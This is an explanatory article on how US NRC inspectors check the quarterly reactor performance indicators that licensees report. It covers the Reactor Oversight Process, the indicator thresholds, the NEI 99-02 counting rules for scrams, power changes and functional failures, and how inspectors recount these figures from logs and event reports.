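# How US nuclear inspectors verify the performance indicator data that reactor operators report

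## What reactor performance indicators are and why their accuracy matters

A reactor performance indicator is a number with a fixed definition that the operator of a US nuclear power plant reports every quarter to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors. Each indicator measures one aspect of plant safety, such as how often the reactor shut down unexpectedly or how much coolant leaked. The NRC has used these numbers since April 2000 to help decide how much inspection each plant gets. The companies that hold the operating licences, which the NRC calls licensees, calculate the numbers themselves. For most of that time, NRC inspectors compared every indicator with plant records once a year. The agency ended that yearly check in 2026 and, according to the NRC's *Change Notice 26-038* (2026), made further checking under the old procedure optional.

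### The Reactor Oversight Process

The indicators are part of the Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC uses to inspect and rate operating reactors. The NRC tested the process at nine sites from June to November 1999 and extended it to almost all operating plants on 2 April 2000. According to the NRC's *Voluntary Submission of Performance Indicator Data* (2000), congressional committees, the industry, public interest groups and the agency's own staff had raised concerns about the earlier system.

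The NRC divides reactor safety into seven areas, which it calls cornerstones. Initiating events are the upsets that could start an accident. Mitigating systems are the pumps, generators and other equipment that would keep an upset from becoming an accident. Barrier integrity covers the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor coolant system and the containment building, which hold radioactive material in. The other four cornerstones are emergency preparedness, occupational radiation safety (for workers), public radiation safety, and security.

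The ratings draw on inspection findings and performance indicators. Inspectors write up a finding when they conclude that a licensee's performance fell short, and licensees report the indicators. Each finding or indicator gets one of four colours. For a finding, green means very low safety significance, white low, yellow moderate and red high. For an indicator, green means performance in the expected range, white performance outside that range but still acceptable, yellow a significant reduction in safety margin and red an unacceptable loss of it. The NRC designed the two scales so that crossing a threshold on either would have a similar meaning and prompt a similar range of action.

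Resident inspectors work full time at one plant and follow its condition daily. Region-based inspectors come from the NRC's regional offices, and the specialists among them normally handle the in-depth inspections of emergency preparedness, radiation safety and physical protection, according to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). Together, resident and region-based inspectors carry out the baseline inspection, the minimum programme for every operating reactor site. A branch chief in the regional office monitors a group of plants and reviews their indicator data each quarter.

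### How a number gets its colour

The NRC generally set the threshold between green and white statistically. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's association, supplied the highest value each plant had recorded for each indicator, and the NRC chose the threshold so that about 95 percent of plants would fall in the green band. It based the higher thresholds on risk estimates where it had them. Its analysts used computer models of plants to find the indicator values at which the expected frequency of reactor core damage would rise by 1 in 100,000 per year of operation, where yellow begins, and by 1 in 10,000, where red begins. These methods and the thresholds below come from the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024).

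The indicator for scrams went through this whole procedure. A scram is a rapid shutdown of a reactor, automatic or manual, and critical hours are the hours during which the reactor sustains a chain reaction. The licensee calculates:

(unplanned scrams in the past four quarters × 7,000) ÷ (critical hours in the past four quarters)

The factor of 7,000 represents one year of operation at 80 percent of capacity, so the result is roughly the number of scrams in a typical year. The indicator turns white above 3, yellow above 6 and red above 25. Some industry representatives objected that counting manual scrams could make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor when they should. The NRC tested a replacement for six months but kept the original, partly because the replacement would probably have missed some scrams and because further refinement would have made accurate reporting take more work.

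Of the indicators that the NRC describes publicly, only the scram rate and the five indices of safety-system reliability can turn red. The agency had no risk figures to justify a red band for the others, so staff set their thresholds using licence limits or judgement. The threshold for emergency drills is rough. NRC staff estimated from inspection reports that plants had succeeded in 96 percent of 1,410 emergency tasks between 1994 and 1997, subtracted 9.7 points as a standard deviation, and rounded the result up to 90 percent. They calculated the 9.7 by taking the square root of the average success rate, which is not a sound way to calculate a standard deviation, and they conceded that the analysis lacked rigour.

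### From colours to inspection: the Action Matrix

The NRC uses a table called the Action Matrix to decide how to respond to a plant's colour ratings. It revised the table on 14 May 2026 in *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the manual chapter that governs the ratings. The outline below shows the revised version.

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | All inputs green, apart from any white findings that the licensee identified itself | Baseline inspection only |
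| 2. Regulatory response | Any other white inputs | Adds an inspection that reviews the licensee's analysis of the causes |
| 3. Degraded performance | One yellow input | Adds a deeper inspection, with an independent look at how far the problem extends |
| 4. Multiple/repetitive degraded cornerstone | Several yellow inputs or one red | Adds a broad inspection that includes the plant's safety culture; the licensee must meet commitments set out in a formal letter |
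| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the licensee can or will protect the public | Orders a shutdown |

The revision changed the entry criteria for Columns 2 to 4, according to the NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026). A plant with only white inputs now goes no further than Column 2, even when two of them are in the same cornerstone. A white inspection finding also no longer moves a plant to Column 2 if the licensee found the problem itself. A white indicator still does, even though licensees always report the indicators themselves.

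If the white indicator that moved a plant to Column 2 returns to green before inspectors have finished the follow-up inspection, the regional office opens a substitute white finding. The plant then stays in Column 2 until the licensee has met the inspection's objectives.

For 2025, under the earlier criteria, the NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in the top category, five in the second and none lower, as Davies reported in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (2026). In practice, then, the indicators affect a reactor's assessment mainly through whether they are green or white.

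### The 17 indicators

The NRC's *Performance Indicator Verification* (2024), the inspection procedure that took effect in January 2025, covers 17 indicators. Five are versions of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI), each for a different safety system. The index combines the system's downtime and equipment failures over the past 12 quarters, both weighted by their effect on the risk of core damage.

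| Cornerstone | Indicator | What it tracks | White when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Unplanned scrams | Rapid shutdowns per 7,000 critical hours | Above 3 |
| | Unplanned power changes | Power changes of more than 20 percent, begun within 72 hours of discovering a problem, per 7,000 critical hours | Above 6 |
| | Unplanned scrams with complications | Scrams that required extra operator actions | Above 1 |
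| Mitigating systems | Safety system functional failures | Events that prevented, or could have prevented, a safety system from doing its job | Above 5 or 6, by reactor type |
| | MSPI: emergency AC power | Backup power when the outside supply fails | Above 1 in a million |
| | MSPI: high-pressure injection | Pumps that force water into a reactor still at high pressure | Same |
| | MSPI: heat removal | Water supply that carries heat away when the normal supply fails | Same |
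| | MSPI: residual heat removal | Cooling for the heat that fuel gives off after shutdown | Same |
| | MSPI: cooling water | Water that cools the other safety equipment | Same |
| Barrier integrity | Coolant activity | Highest monthly radioactivity of the coolant, a sign of damaged fuel cladding | Above 50 percent of the licence limit |
| | Coolant leakage | Highest monthly leak rate | Above 50 percent of the licence limit |
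| Emergency preparedness | Drill and exercise performance | Share of emergency classifications, notifications and protective recommendations that staff made promptly and correctly | Below 90 percent |
| | Drill participation | Share of key emergency staff who took part in a drill or real event in the past two years | Below 80 percent |
| | Emergency-facility readiness | Losses of an emergency facility or essential equipment for more than 168 hours with no substitute in place | 1 or more in a quarter |
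| Occupational radiation safety | Exposure control | Lapses in controlling high-radiation areas, and unintended doses to workers | Above 2 |
| Public radiation safety | Effluent occurrences | Radioactive releases above set dose values | Above 1 |
| Security | Security equipment | Performance of equipment protecting the inner area of the site | Not public |

An MSPI can also turn white because a system's equipment has failed too often, regardless of the risk figure. The index does not apply to new reactors with passive safety systems, such as the AP1000, so they have 12 indicators. The Commission withholds the details of the security indicator to avoid helping an adversary.

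The newest indicator measures emergency-facility readiness. In January 2025 it replaced one that measured the percentage of a plant's warning sirens that worked in regular tests. The NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency expect local authorities to adopt a national alert system as their main way of warning the public, and a plant that no longer relies on sirens has no siren data to report.

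For the original set of indicators, the NRC looked for quantities it could measure objectively and verify. It dropped a proposed indicator for containment leakage partly because some licensees recorded the leakage before doing any work on it and others only afterwards, so their figures would not have been comparable. The agency then compared the indicators with its existing judgements of 17 reactors. The indicators generally separated the poor performers from the superior ones. They did less well at telling average plants apart, and they missed some poorly rated plants with design problems. Nobody had developed a valid indicator for design problems, so the NRC relies on inspection to find them.

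### Voluntary reports, binding accuracy

No regulation requires licensees to submit indicators. The industry proposed that plants send in the data, and in March 2000 the NRC asked licensees to do so within 21 days of the end of each quarter. They were to follow NEI 99-02, the reporting guideline that NEI publishes and the NRC accepts. NEI had told the agency that licensees supported the new system and planned to take part. Because the reporting was voluntary, the NRC did not do the analysis its rules require when it imposes new requirements on existing plants.

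The NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), section 50.9 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.9), requires the information that a licensee provides to the agency to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The rule dates from December 1987, about 12 years before the Reactor Oversight Process began, and makes no exception for information that a licensee volunteers. The NRC regards the counting rules in NEI 99-02 as standards that licensees have imposed on themselves, so departing from them does not in itself break a regulation. However, a licensee that departs from them may have given the NRC inaccurate information, which the agency can treat as a violation.

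### What a wrong green would do

The NRC built on the plants' own data partly because licence conditions already required plants to measure some of it, such as coolant radioactivity and leakage. The agency also expected fixed definitions to make its assessments more objective, and the reports to let it inspect less. In baseline inspections, inspectors examine all the important aspects of areas that have no indicator, such as design. Where an indicator measures performance well enough, they only check from time to time that it supplies the intended data. An error in such an indicator therefore affects an area that inspectors deliberately examine less.

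Suppose a reactor ran for 7,000 critical hours over four quarters and had four unplanned scrams. Its indicator is 4.0, which is white, so the plant moves to Column 2. The licensee has to analyse the causes, and inspectors review that analysis. If the licensee leaves out one scram, the indicator is 3.0. Because white begins above 3.0, the plant stays in Column 1 and does not get the extra inspection. An error in the hours can have the same effect. Three scrams in 6,000 critical hours give 3.5, but a licensee that overstated the hours as 7,000 would report 3.0.

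Operators are unlikely to leave a scram out of their reports, because resident inspectors would know that the reactor had shut down. Operators can more easily miscount the hours that equipment was out of service or misjudge whether a power change counts as unplanned. The NRC accepts that some indicators are difficult to verify from plant records, and that inaccurate or incomplete indicator data may leave a cornerstone without an adequate evaluation. An indicator can wrongly stay green because someone at the plant misread a definition, not only because someone falsified an entry.

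Errors that make a plant's performance look worse than it is are less of a worry. If an indicator is wrongly reported as white instead of green, the plant gets an inspection it did not need, so the licensee has every reason to find and correct the mistake. The licensee faces no consequences for a wrongly green indicator until someone compares the number with the records.

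## How a plant counts and reports under the industry guideline

The licensee first decides which events count toward each indicator, using the industry guideline NEI 99-02. For each indicator, the guideline provides a definition, a formula, examples of what to include and leave out, and clarifying notes. Most scrams are easy to classify, but harder cases depend on a power level, when someone discovered a fault, or the meaning of "rapid".

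### Who writes the guideline

A task force at the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) maintains the guideline, NEI 99-02. Its members come from the utilities that run the plants, from vendors and from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up to promote safe operation. An earlier NEI group drafted the first version with NRC staff, according to Revision 7, *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013). NEI and the NRC produce the text jointly, according to the NRC's web page *Performance Indicator Guidance*.

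The NRC uses notices called regulatory issue summaries to tell licensees that it accepts NEI 99-02 for reporting. It did so in a revised version of its 2000 request for the data, and the NRC's *NEI 99-02, Revision 2, Voluntary Submission of Performance Indicator Data* (2001) endorses the second revision. Licensees may take definitions from other documents only if NEI 99-02 refers to them. The only other material with the same standing as the guideline is the set of answers that the NRC has approved through the frequently-asked-questions (FAQ) process, in which it and the industry settle unclear cases. A plant therefore has to read the current revision together with every answer approved since.

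On its guidance page, the NRC instructs licensees to use Revision 8 of the guideline for data from 1 January 2025. Revision 7, dated 31 August 2013, governed data from October 2013 to the end of 2024. NEI had planned to send the NRC a draft of Revision 8 in August 2023, but the work took more than a year longer. NRC staff made 23 comments on the draft and discussed it with NEI at public webinars in March 2024 (NRC, *Public Meeting Schedule*, 2024) and August 2024. Benney (2024) reported in an NRC memo of 17 December, *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting*, that the final text was public and would apply from the new year.

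Most of the changes in Revision 8 of the guideline incorporated decisions that the NRC and the industry had already made. More than 50 FAQs had accumulated since 2013, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 99-02, Rev. 8* (2024), a presentation to the NRC. The revision reorganises the sections on the Mitigating Systems Performance Index and rewrites the section on emergency preparedness to cover the new indicator for emergency-facility readiness. It also clarifies the tests for complicated scrams, with separate criteria for the AP1000 reactor, and the rules for some power changes. According to the NRC, its staff and NEI discussed another review in 2025, which would begin with complicated scrams and the Mitigating Systems Performance Index.

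### From the event to the NRC website

A licensee whose reactor scrams on 10 February has until 21 April to report the scram, or until the next federal working day if the 21st falls on a weekend or holiday. By then, someone has to decide whether the scram counts.

NEI 99-02 does not assign that decision to a particular job title, so each company can organise the work as it likes. Several people's judgements affect the result. A licensed operator declares the reactor critical, which determines whether a later scram can count at all. Engineers may have to work out whether a faulty system could still have done its job. Other staff write the licensee event report, which NRC rules require for certain events whether or not the plant takes part in the indicator programme.

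For most indicators, licensees count an event in the quarter when they identified the problem. This is simple for a scram, but a fault in standby equipment may have existed for weeks before anyone noticed it, and engineers may need more time to calculate whether it mattered. If they have not finished when the report is due, the licensee adds a comment saying the evaluation is incomplete.

Plant staff enter the data into a shared industry system. Under Revision 7 this was INPO's Consolidated Data Entry software. It replaced an NEI website, and in December 2003 the NRC confirmed that plants could use it, according to the NRC's *Archived FAQs*, a collection of past rulings. Revision 8 refers instead to the Industry Reporting and Information System. The software turns the entries into a text file for each reactor. For the scram indicator, the file needs only the number of unplanned scrams and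 critical hours in the latest quarter, because the NRC already has the earlier data. If an indicator measures a whole station, the licensee reports the same value for each reactor there.

Under Revision 7, the licensee emails the files to the NRC. The agency replies with the same files attached, generally within two business days. The licensee compares them with the originals and has four business days from its first email to report any problem. This comparison catches files damaged in transit, but it cannot catch a scram that the licensee left out. To prevent such errors, the Nuclear Energy Institute asks for "standard commercial quality practices" because NRC rules on accuracy apply to the data.

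The NRC then publishes the data on its website, along with the licensee's comments. The quarterly report has a general comment field and one field for each indicator, and the licensee should write in terms that the public can understand. It should comment when, for example:

- an indicator has crossed a threshold, with a brief explanation that the licensee repeats in later quarters as necessary;
- it has revised earlier data, in which case it states which periods changed and whether the colour did;
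- it has submitted an FAQ that could affect the data;
- it is reporting a safety system functional failure, for which it gives the number of the licensee event report;
- the NRC let the reactor keep running when it would otherwise have had to cut power by more than 20 percent.

The last of these comments covers an event that the indicator leaves out. The NRC can issue a notice of enforcement discretion, which allows a plant to depart temporarily from a licence condition. If the notice makes a power reduction unnecessary, the licensee has no power change to count, and readers of the website learn of the avoided reduction only from the comment.

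### Correcting an earlier quarter

A licensee that finds an error in earlier data uses the same software to produce a change report. If the wrong and corrected values fall in the same colour band, the licensee can include the correction in its next quarterly report, with a short explanation. If the correction moves the indicator across a threshold, the licensee should send it as soon as practical. Updates to a plant's risk model, which affect the Mitigating Systems Performance Index, follow a separate timetable.

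In January 2001 the NRC ruled that a licensee must revise its data once it determines the correct information, regardless of the cause of the error. The ruling answered a question that mentioned missing information and wilful acts. Under Revision 7 of the guideline, the licensee needs to amend old data only as far back as necessary to make the current indicator correct. A scram omitted two years ago no longer affects a four-quarter indicator, so the licensee would not need to amend that quarter, and the public record could continue to show green where it should have shown white.

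A licensee does not have to recalculate past data when a definition changes, as long as it followed the guideline revision and FAQ answers in force when it reported. A plant's indicator can therefore shift between 2024 and 2025 partly because Revision 8 replaced Revision 7.

### Unplanned scrams

In Revision 7 the Nuclear Energy Institute defines a scram as a shutdown by "the rapid addition of negative reactivity by any means". Control rods and boron, for example, add negative reactivity, which slows the chain reaction. A scram counts towards the indicator if the reactor was critical and the scram was unplanned, meaning it was not an intentional part of an operation or test under a normal procedure. A scram is not planned just because a test had a high chance of causing it.

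The licensee therefore counts scrams that follow equipment failures, false signals and human error, as well as those that operators initiate under an abnormal or emergency procedure. It leaves out the following:

- scrams that are part of a test;
- scram signals while the reactor is already subcritical, meaning that it cannot sustain a chain reaction;
- manual scrams at or below 35 percent power that complete a planned shutdown under normal procedures;
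- shutdowns in anticipation of an outside event such as a tornado.

Plants often shut down to comply with their technical specifications, the licence conditions that limit how long a reactor can run with equipment out of service. The manual scram at the end of the normal shutdown procedure does not count, but a scram to avoid overrunning the time limit does.

The NRC has published rulings on how to apply the definition. After the 2003 blackout caused several reactors to scram, plants asked whether they had to count scrams caused by the grid. They did, because the definition has no exemption for outside causes. An earlier ruling, from 2001, concerned operators who meant to end a planned shutdown with a manual scram at 25 percent power. At 28 percent, they received a report of an apparently imminent equipment failure and scrammed the reactor at once. The equipment had only a minor problem,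 but the scram counted because the operators had acted above the power level in their procedure. It would probably count under Revision 7 as well, even though 28 percent is below that revision's 35 percent limit, because the operators were responding to a suspected failure rather than completing the normal procedure.

The NRC ruled that an unplanned reactor shutdown at the Oconee plant in South Carolina on 31 December 2004 was not a scram because it was not "rapid". A software error had made the control system raise power faster than the operators intended. When they intervened, the system pushed the control rods in far enough to stop the chain reaction, but at normal speed. The operators then inserted the remaining rods by hand.

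At Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, the dispute was about whether the reactor was critical when operators tripped it. They had declared it critical at 1:06 a.m. on 23 November 2003 and were running tests at very low power when a control rod dropped into the core. They tripped the reactor at 5:19 a.m. The resident inspectors wanted the scram counted, partly because the control-room log contained only an entry that the reactor was critical. The company, PSEG, cited plant-computer data showing that the reactor was subcritical before the rod fell. Its procedure also required operators to insert all the rods only if the reactor was subcritical, and they had inserted them all. The NRC accepted that the scram did not count.

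The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) wanted Revision 8 to include examples that separate planned manual scrams from unplanned ones. One concerned manual scrams after operators disconnect the generator to shut down the reactor. Another concerned tests after major turbine work, when staff expect some vibration and may have to stop the turbine. NEI says it removed the examples from the draft after questions from the NRC and proposed discussing them at later meetings.

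### Working out the scram rate

Take a reactor that had three unplanned scrams in 7,800 critical hours over four quarters. The formula for the indicator gives:

3 × 7,000 ÷ 7,800 = 2.69

The guideline calls for rounding to the precision of the threshold, so the indicator is 2.7 and stays green, under the threshold of 3.0. One more scram in the same hours changes the colour:

4 × 7,000 ÷ 7,800 = 3.59

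The indicator is now 3.6, which is white. If the oldest of the four scrams happened in the first quarter of the period, it drops out of the next calculation. The indicator then returns to green unless the reactor scrams again or runs for far fewer hours.

A reactor that has run for fewer than 2,400 critical hours in the four quarters gets "N/A" instead of a value, since dividing by a small number can make the rate misleadingly high. The licensee still reports its scrams and hours. Together with the rounding rule, this minimum fixes how many scrams it takes to turn the indicator white:

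| Unplanned scrams in four quarters | Critical hours at which the indicator is white |
|---|---|
| 1 | None: at the 2,400-hour minimum the value is 2.9 |
| 2 | 2,400 to 4,590 |
| 3 | 2,400 to 6,885 (yellow at the low end of the range) |
| 4 | From about 4,630 up to a full year: even 8,760 hours gives 3.2 (yellow or worse below that) |

For a reactor that runs most of the year, the colour depends almost entirely on the number of scrams. In the example with three scrams, the licensee would have to overstate critical hours by more than 900, or about 38 days of operation, before the error hid a white result.

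### Unplanned power changes

This indicator uses the same formula, with power changes in place of scrams. In 7,800 critical hours, six changes give 5.4, which is green, and seven give 6.3, which is white. A change counts if it exceeds 20 percent of full power and operators began it less than 72 hours after discovering the abnormal condition that made it necessary. Uncontrolled power swings of more than 20 percent also count, unless they are an expected part of a planned operation or test.

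Suppose an operator finds a leaking valve at 8 a.m. on Monday, and the repair requires a cut to 60 percent power. The reduction counts if it begins at 7 a.m. on Thursday, 71 hours later, but not if it begins at 9 a.m. The Nuclear Energy Institute chose 72 hours as the typical time a plant needs to assess a problem and to prepare and approve the work orders, procedures and safety reviews for a repair. The amount of planning does not affect the count, so even a well-prepared reduction counts if it begins after 71 hours. This could tempt a plant near the threshold to wait.

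The licensee must be able to prove when it discovered the condition and when it began to reduce power, because the result depends on both times. It can use logs, troubleshooting plans, meeting minutes or entries in the corrective action program, the plant's database of problems. The time of discovery can be hard to determine when equipment deteriorates slowly. If staff found the problem more than 72 hours earlier and planned to reduce power once it reached a set limit, the reduction does not count unless the equipment suddenly gets worse and passes the limit, so that operators have to respond quickly. If staff had made no plan, a sudden deterioration counts as a new condition and the 72 hours start again.

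One mistake can count as two power changes. In an example from the guideline, an operator opens the wrong breaker and power falls by more than 20 percent. The operator responds to an alarm by closing the breaker, and power rises by more than 20 percent. The licensee counts both changes because neither followed an approved procedure. If the operator had used an approved procedure to restore the equipment, only the first change would count.

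The licensee does not count power reductions that the grid's dispatcher requests, power changes made to adjust the pattern of control rods, or reductions made before hurricanes or range fires. It can also leave out some reductions caused by jellyfish, seaweed or ice at the cooling-water intake. If such a problem follows a predictable pattern, the plant must have a monitoring procedure or have made a permanent modification to prevent it. When monitoring detects the problem, staff must also have followed a procedure written for that specific condition; a general emergency procedure is not enough. If the inspectors disagree with the licensee about an exemption, the case goes to the FAQ process.

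A power reduction can also end in a scram. If both have the same cause, the licensee counts only the scram. If the causes differ, it counts each event under its own indicator. The NRC applied this rule in 2001 to a plant that had reduced power because of a leak in the generator's cooling system. When operators took the turbine out of service, air leaked in through a badly tightened cover elsewhere, the condenser lost its vacuum and the operators had to scram the reactor. The licensee argued that the events were related and only the scram should count. The NRC ruled that both events counted, because the cooling system leak had caused the power reduction and the loss of vacuum had caused the scram.

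Revision 8 clarifies how to count an unrelated fault that staff deal with during a planned power reduction. Under Revision 7, a fault that could have required its own 20 percent reduction did not count if staff repaired it while power was already down. If they had to cut power by more than another 20 percent, that counted as a new unplanned change.

### Safety system functional failures

The safety system functional failure indicator counts events or conditions that prevented, or could have prevented, a system from shutting down the reactor, removing leftover heat, controlling a release of radioactive material or limiting the consequences of an accident. It turns white above five failures in four quarters for pressurised water reactors and above six for boiling water reactors. Unlike a scram or a power change, such a failure may appear only in an engineer's analysis. Many involve no broken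 equipment. For instance, an engineer may find that a pump's mounting might not survive an earthquake. Because the count mixes potential and actual failures in systems of very different importance, the Nuclear Energy Institute regards it only as a possible early sign of more serious trouble.

The definition repeats the wording of an NRC rule, section 50.73(a)(2)(v) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which requires a licensee event report for the same conditions. For both the indicator and the event report, the licensee therefore has to judge whether it was reasonable to expect that the condition would stop the system from doing its job. Because the rule's paragraphs overlap, the licensee may have filed the event under a different one, so staff have to consider for each report whether paragraph (a)(2)(v) also applied.

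The clarifying notes then turn events into a number:

- One event that disables several systems counts as one failure.
- If staff find more problems while investigating a failure, those do not add to the count.
- Taking a system out of service for planned maintenance does not normally count.
- If the licensee declared a system inoperable, but an engineering analysis later showed that it could have done its job, the event does not count.

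The count for repeated failures from the same problem depends on what staff knew and whether they declared the system operable. If they knew of a fault, tried to repair it and declared the system operable, but later found that the system had been inoperable the whole time, each failure counts, even if the licensee described them all in one event report. If they instead declared the system inoperable and left it that way, further failures from the same problem do not count. If nobody had noticed the fault, only one failure counts.

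The exclusion for engineering analyses gives the licensee the most room for judgement, because its own engineers can remove a failure from the count after the event. The NRC therefore asked inspectors to check that the assumptions in these analyses were valid. Revision 8 also incorporates two FAQ answers on this indicator, one about protection against tornado debris and one that arose from an event at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

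Unlike the other two indicators, this one assigns a failure to a quarter by the date of the event report, not the date of discovery. A condition found in March counts in the second quarter if the licensee dated its report in May. If the licensee revises a report to include a functional failure that the original did not identify, the failure counts in the quarter of the revision. Anyone checking the count against plant records needs to use the report dates, because the dates in the control-room log may fall in a different quarter.

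## Checking a reported count against plant records

An inspector checks the number a licensee reported for an indicator by counting again from a record that plant staff made for another purpose, and then works out the reason for any difference. For scrams, that record is usually a licensee event report, and for coolant radioactivity it is the chemistry laboratory's results.

The NRC set out a check for each indicator in its verification procedure, IP 71151. The checks below come from the version that took effect in January 2025, with some detail from a 2004 version. At a meeting in 2026, NRC staff said they had redistributed the verification work among other inspections.

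### Recounting and sampling

The licensee's own employees write almost all the records that inspectors use. Comparing these records with the reported count is still useful because different people write them for different reasons. A control-room operator logs a scram so that the next shift knows the state of the reactor, and someone else later enters the quarterly total. If that person leaves out the scram, the log still contains it. The comparison fails if someone copied one record from the other, because both have the same error. It also fails if nobody recorded the event.

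When an indicator was new, or a plant had just started reporting, inspectors verified all the data behind the reported value. A full check shows whether staff have understood the indicator's definition. In later checks, inspectors sampled the data reported since the last check. In the 2004 version of its instructions, the NRC told inspectors to choose the sample using their judgement and not to try to verify every input. Inspectors also had to search the corrective action program for earlier problems with collecting the data and find out whether the licensee had corrected its reports.

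Some indicators depend on measurements. If a technician takes a coolant sample incorrectly, the laboratory record and the reported value will match, but both will be wrong. The NRC therefore suggested that inspectors watch staff collect the data where this would help. Inspectors could do this during another inspection, such as one of routine equipment tests, and record the time under that inspection.

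### Scrams and critical hours

The inspector goes through the licensee event reports, picks out those that describe a scram, and decides from each account whether the reactor was critical and the scram unplanned. The inspector assigns each scram to a quarter by the date it occurred, not the date of the event report, and then compares the total with the reported number.

This check can catch a scram that the licensee left out, put in the wrong quarter or wrongly classed as planned. Inspectors also know about most scrams independently. Unit 2 at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania scrammed on 28 October 2025 after its main generator tripped, and inspectors evaluated the event that same quarter, according to the NRC inspection report *Susquehanna Steam Electric Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026). Anyone later checking the plant's scram count could start from that report.

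A scram that staff wrongly classify as planned is harder to find than one they forgot to count. NRC rules do not require an event report for a scram that was part of a planned sequence, so staff may leave the misclassified scram out of both the event reports and the indicator. The inspector would then find it only in the operating log.

The licensee can also count the scrams correctly but report the wrong number of critical hours. The reactor in the earlier example had three scrams in a reported 7,800 critical hours, which gave a green value of 2.7. To check the hours, the inspector uses the operating log to add up the time between each declaration that the reactor was critical and the next shutdown. If the log shows only 6,800 hours because whoever compiled the data overlooked a six-week outage, the correct value is 3.1, which is white.

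The indicator for unplanned power changes uses the same hours as its denominator, so one mistake in the hours can hide two white indicators. The table includes an assumed six power changes for the reactor, and the power change indicator turns white above 6.0.

| Critical hours | Value for three scrams | Value for six power changes |
|---|---|---|
| 7,800 (reported) | 2.7, green | 5.4, green |
| 6,900 | 3.0, green | 6.1, white |
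| 6,800 | 3.1, white | 6.2, white |

At 6,900 hours, the scram formula gives 3.04, which rounds to 3.0, so the indicator stays green. An inspector who didn't round would wrongly tell the licensee that the indicator had crossed the threshold.

A small error in the reported hours can change an indicator's colour when its value is near a threshold. For example, three scrams give a white value at 6,880 hours and a green one at 6,890. In 2004 the NRC asked inspectors to check the hours only if an error could move the result across a threshold. By 2025 it had dropped that condition and required them to verify the hours in every check.

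### Power changes

A power reduction does not by itself require an event report, so inspectors need other records. In 2004 the NRC suggested operating logs, monthly operating reports, the corrective action program, maintenance records and earlier inspection reports. The inspector can use the reactor's power history to list every power change of more than 20 percent, then ask which exclusion applied to each one the licensee did not count.

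Inspectors can start with the NRC's quarterly inspection reports, which summarise each reactor's power history. At Susquehanna, the NRC recorded that Unit 1 dropped to 64 percent power on 10 November 2025 and 69 percent on 10 December, and that Unit 2 dropped to 66 percent on 23 November. Operators made these reductions to change the control rod pattern or run tests, and the guideline excludes both kinds from the count if staff planned them. Unit 1 also shut down on 12 November for a maintenance outage. Whether that shutdown counts depends on when staff discovered the problem that led to it, which the inspector would have to find in the plant's records.

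The inspector can check the log and the corrective action program to confirm when the licensee discovered a problem and when it started to reduce power. If the licensee says that staff found a leaking valve four days before the reduction, but the first entry about the valve dates from only two days before, the change probably counts. The inspector should also measure the change with the power indication that operators use to control the plant, as NEI (2013) specifies in Revision 7 of the guideline. Another instrument might show a change of 21 percent where that one shows 19.

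An early record does not always show when staff discovered a problem. Meeting minutes may mention unusual vibration in a pump four days before operators reduce power to replace a bearing. The inspector then has to judge whether staff had already discovered the condition that required the reduction or only a symptom of it.

Inspectors also cannot tell from a recount whether operators chose to delay a power reduction. If operators wait until 73 hours after discovering a problem, the logs will match the reported count and the licensee will have followed the guideline. In 2004 the NRC told inspectors to watch for changes in normal practice meant to avoid a count, and gave this delay as its example. To recognise such a delay, an inspector has to know how quickly the plant usually acts and ask why it took longer this time.

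### Complicated scrams

Complicated scrams are a subset of the unplanned scrams, so the inspector already has the list and needs only to check how the licensee classified each one. Revision 7 has six yes-or-no questions for each reactor type, and one "yes" makes a scram complicated. For a pressurised water reactor, the questions ask whether:

- two or more control rods failed to insert fully;
- the turbine failed to trip, meaning that its steam supply did not shut off as it should;
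- an emergency electrical bus lost power for more than 10 minutes;
- the reactor received a signal to start emergency water injection;
- main feedwater, the normal water supply to the steam generators, was unavailable and operators could not have restored it with approved procedures;
- operators had to use another emergency procedure to complete their response.

The event report and operating log contain most of the evidence. If the log shows that a bus lost power at 14:05 and operators restored it at 14:20, the scram was complicated, even if the licensee reported otherwise. The indicator turns white when a plant has more than one complicated scram in four quarters, so misclassifying a single scram can keep it green.

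The feedwater question is harder to check because it concerns what operators could have done. NEI expects them to be able to start feeding the steam generators again within about 30 minutes of recognising the need. If they never needed feedwater, the log will contain no attempt to restart it, so the inspector has to establish the condition of the pumps at the time and whether the necessary procedure existed before the scram. If the system needed a repair before it could restart, the answer is "yes".

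### Functional failures and the engineering-analysis exclusion

For safety system functional failures, the inspector lists the event reports by report date, counts those the licensee filed under paragraph (a)(2)(v) of the reporting rule, and compares the total with the reported count. The inspector can match each failure to its report using the event report numbers in the licensee's comments.

At stations with more than one reactor, the inspector also checks the "Other Facilities" field on the event report form. If a fault disables cooling water that two reactors share, the licensee may file one report under Unit 1 and name Unit 2 in that field, but count the failure only in Unit 1's data. The NRC asked inspectors to determine whether the failure also applied to the other reactor and, if so, whether the licensee should have counted it there.

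The inspector may also find event reports under paragraph (a)(2)(v) that the licensee did not count because its engineers later concluded that the system could have done its job. The inspector must check that the licensee was entitled to use this exclusion, that the assumptions in the analysis were valid, and that the engineers considered the definition of a functional failure.

Suppose operators find a cracked pipe fitting on an emergency pump and declare the pump's system inoperable. Engineers later calculate that enough water would still have reached the reactor. The inspector might ask:

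- whether the engineers used the crack as staff found it or a smaller one;
- whether they assumed the pressure and temperature of an accident or of a routine test;
- how long the pump would have had to run, and whether the crack could have grown in that time.

If the calculation covers one hour but the pump would have to run for 24, it does not support the exclusion. The inspector needs the analysis itself, because the event report may give only its conclusion. Of all the record checks, this one depends most on technical skill. An inspector can find a doubtful assumption in a calculation but may not be able to tell whether a missing failure mechanism would have changed the answer.

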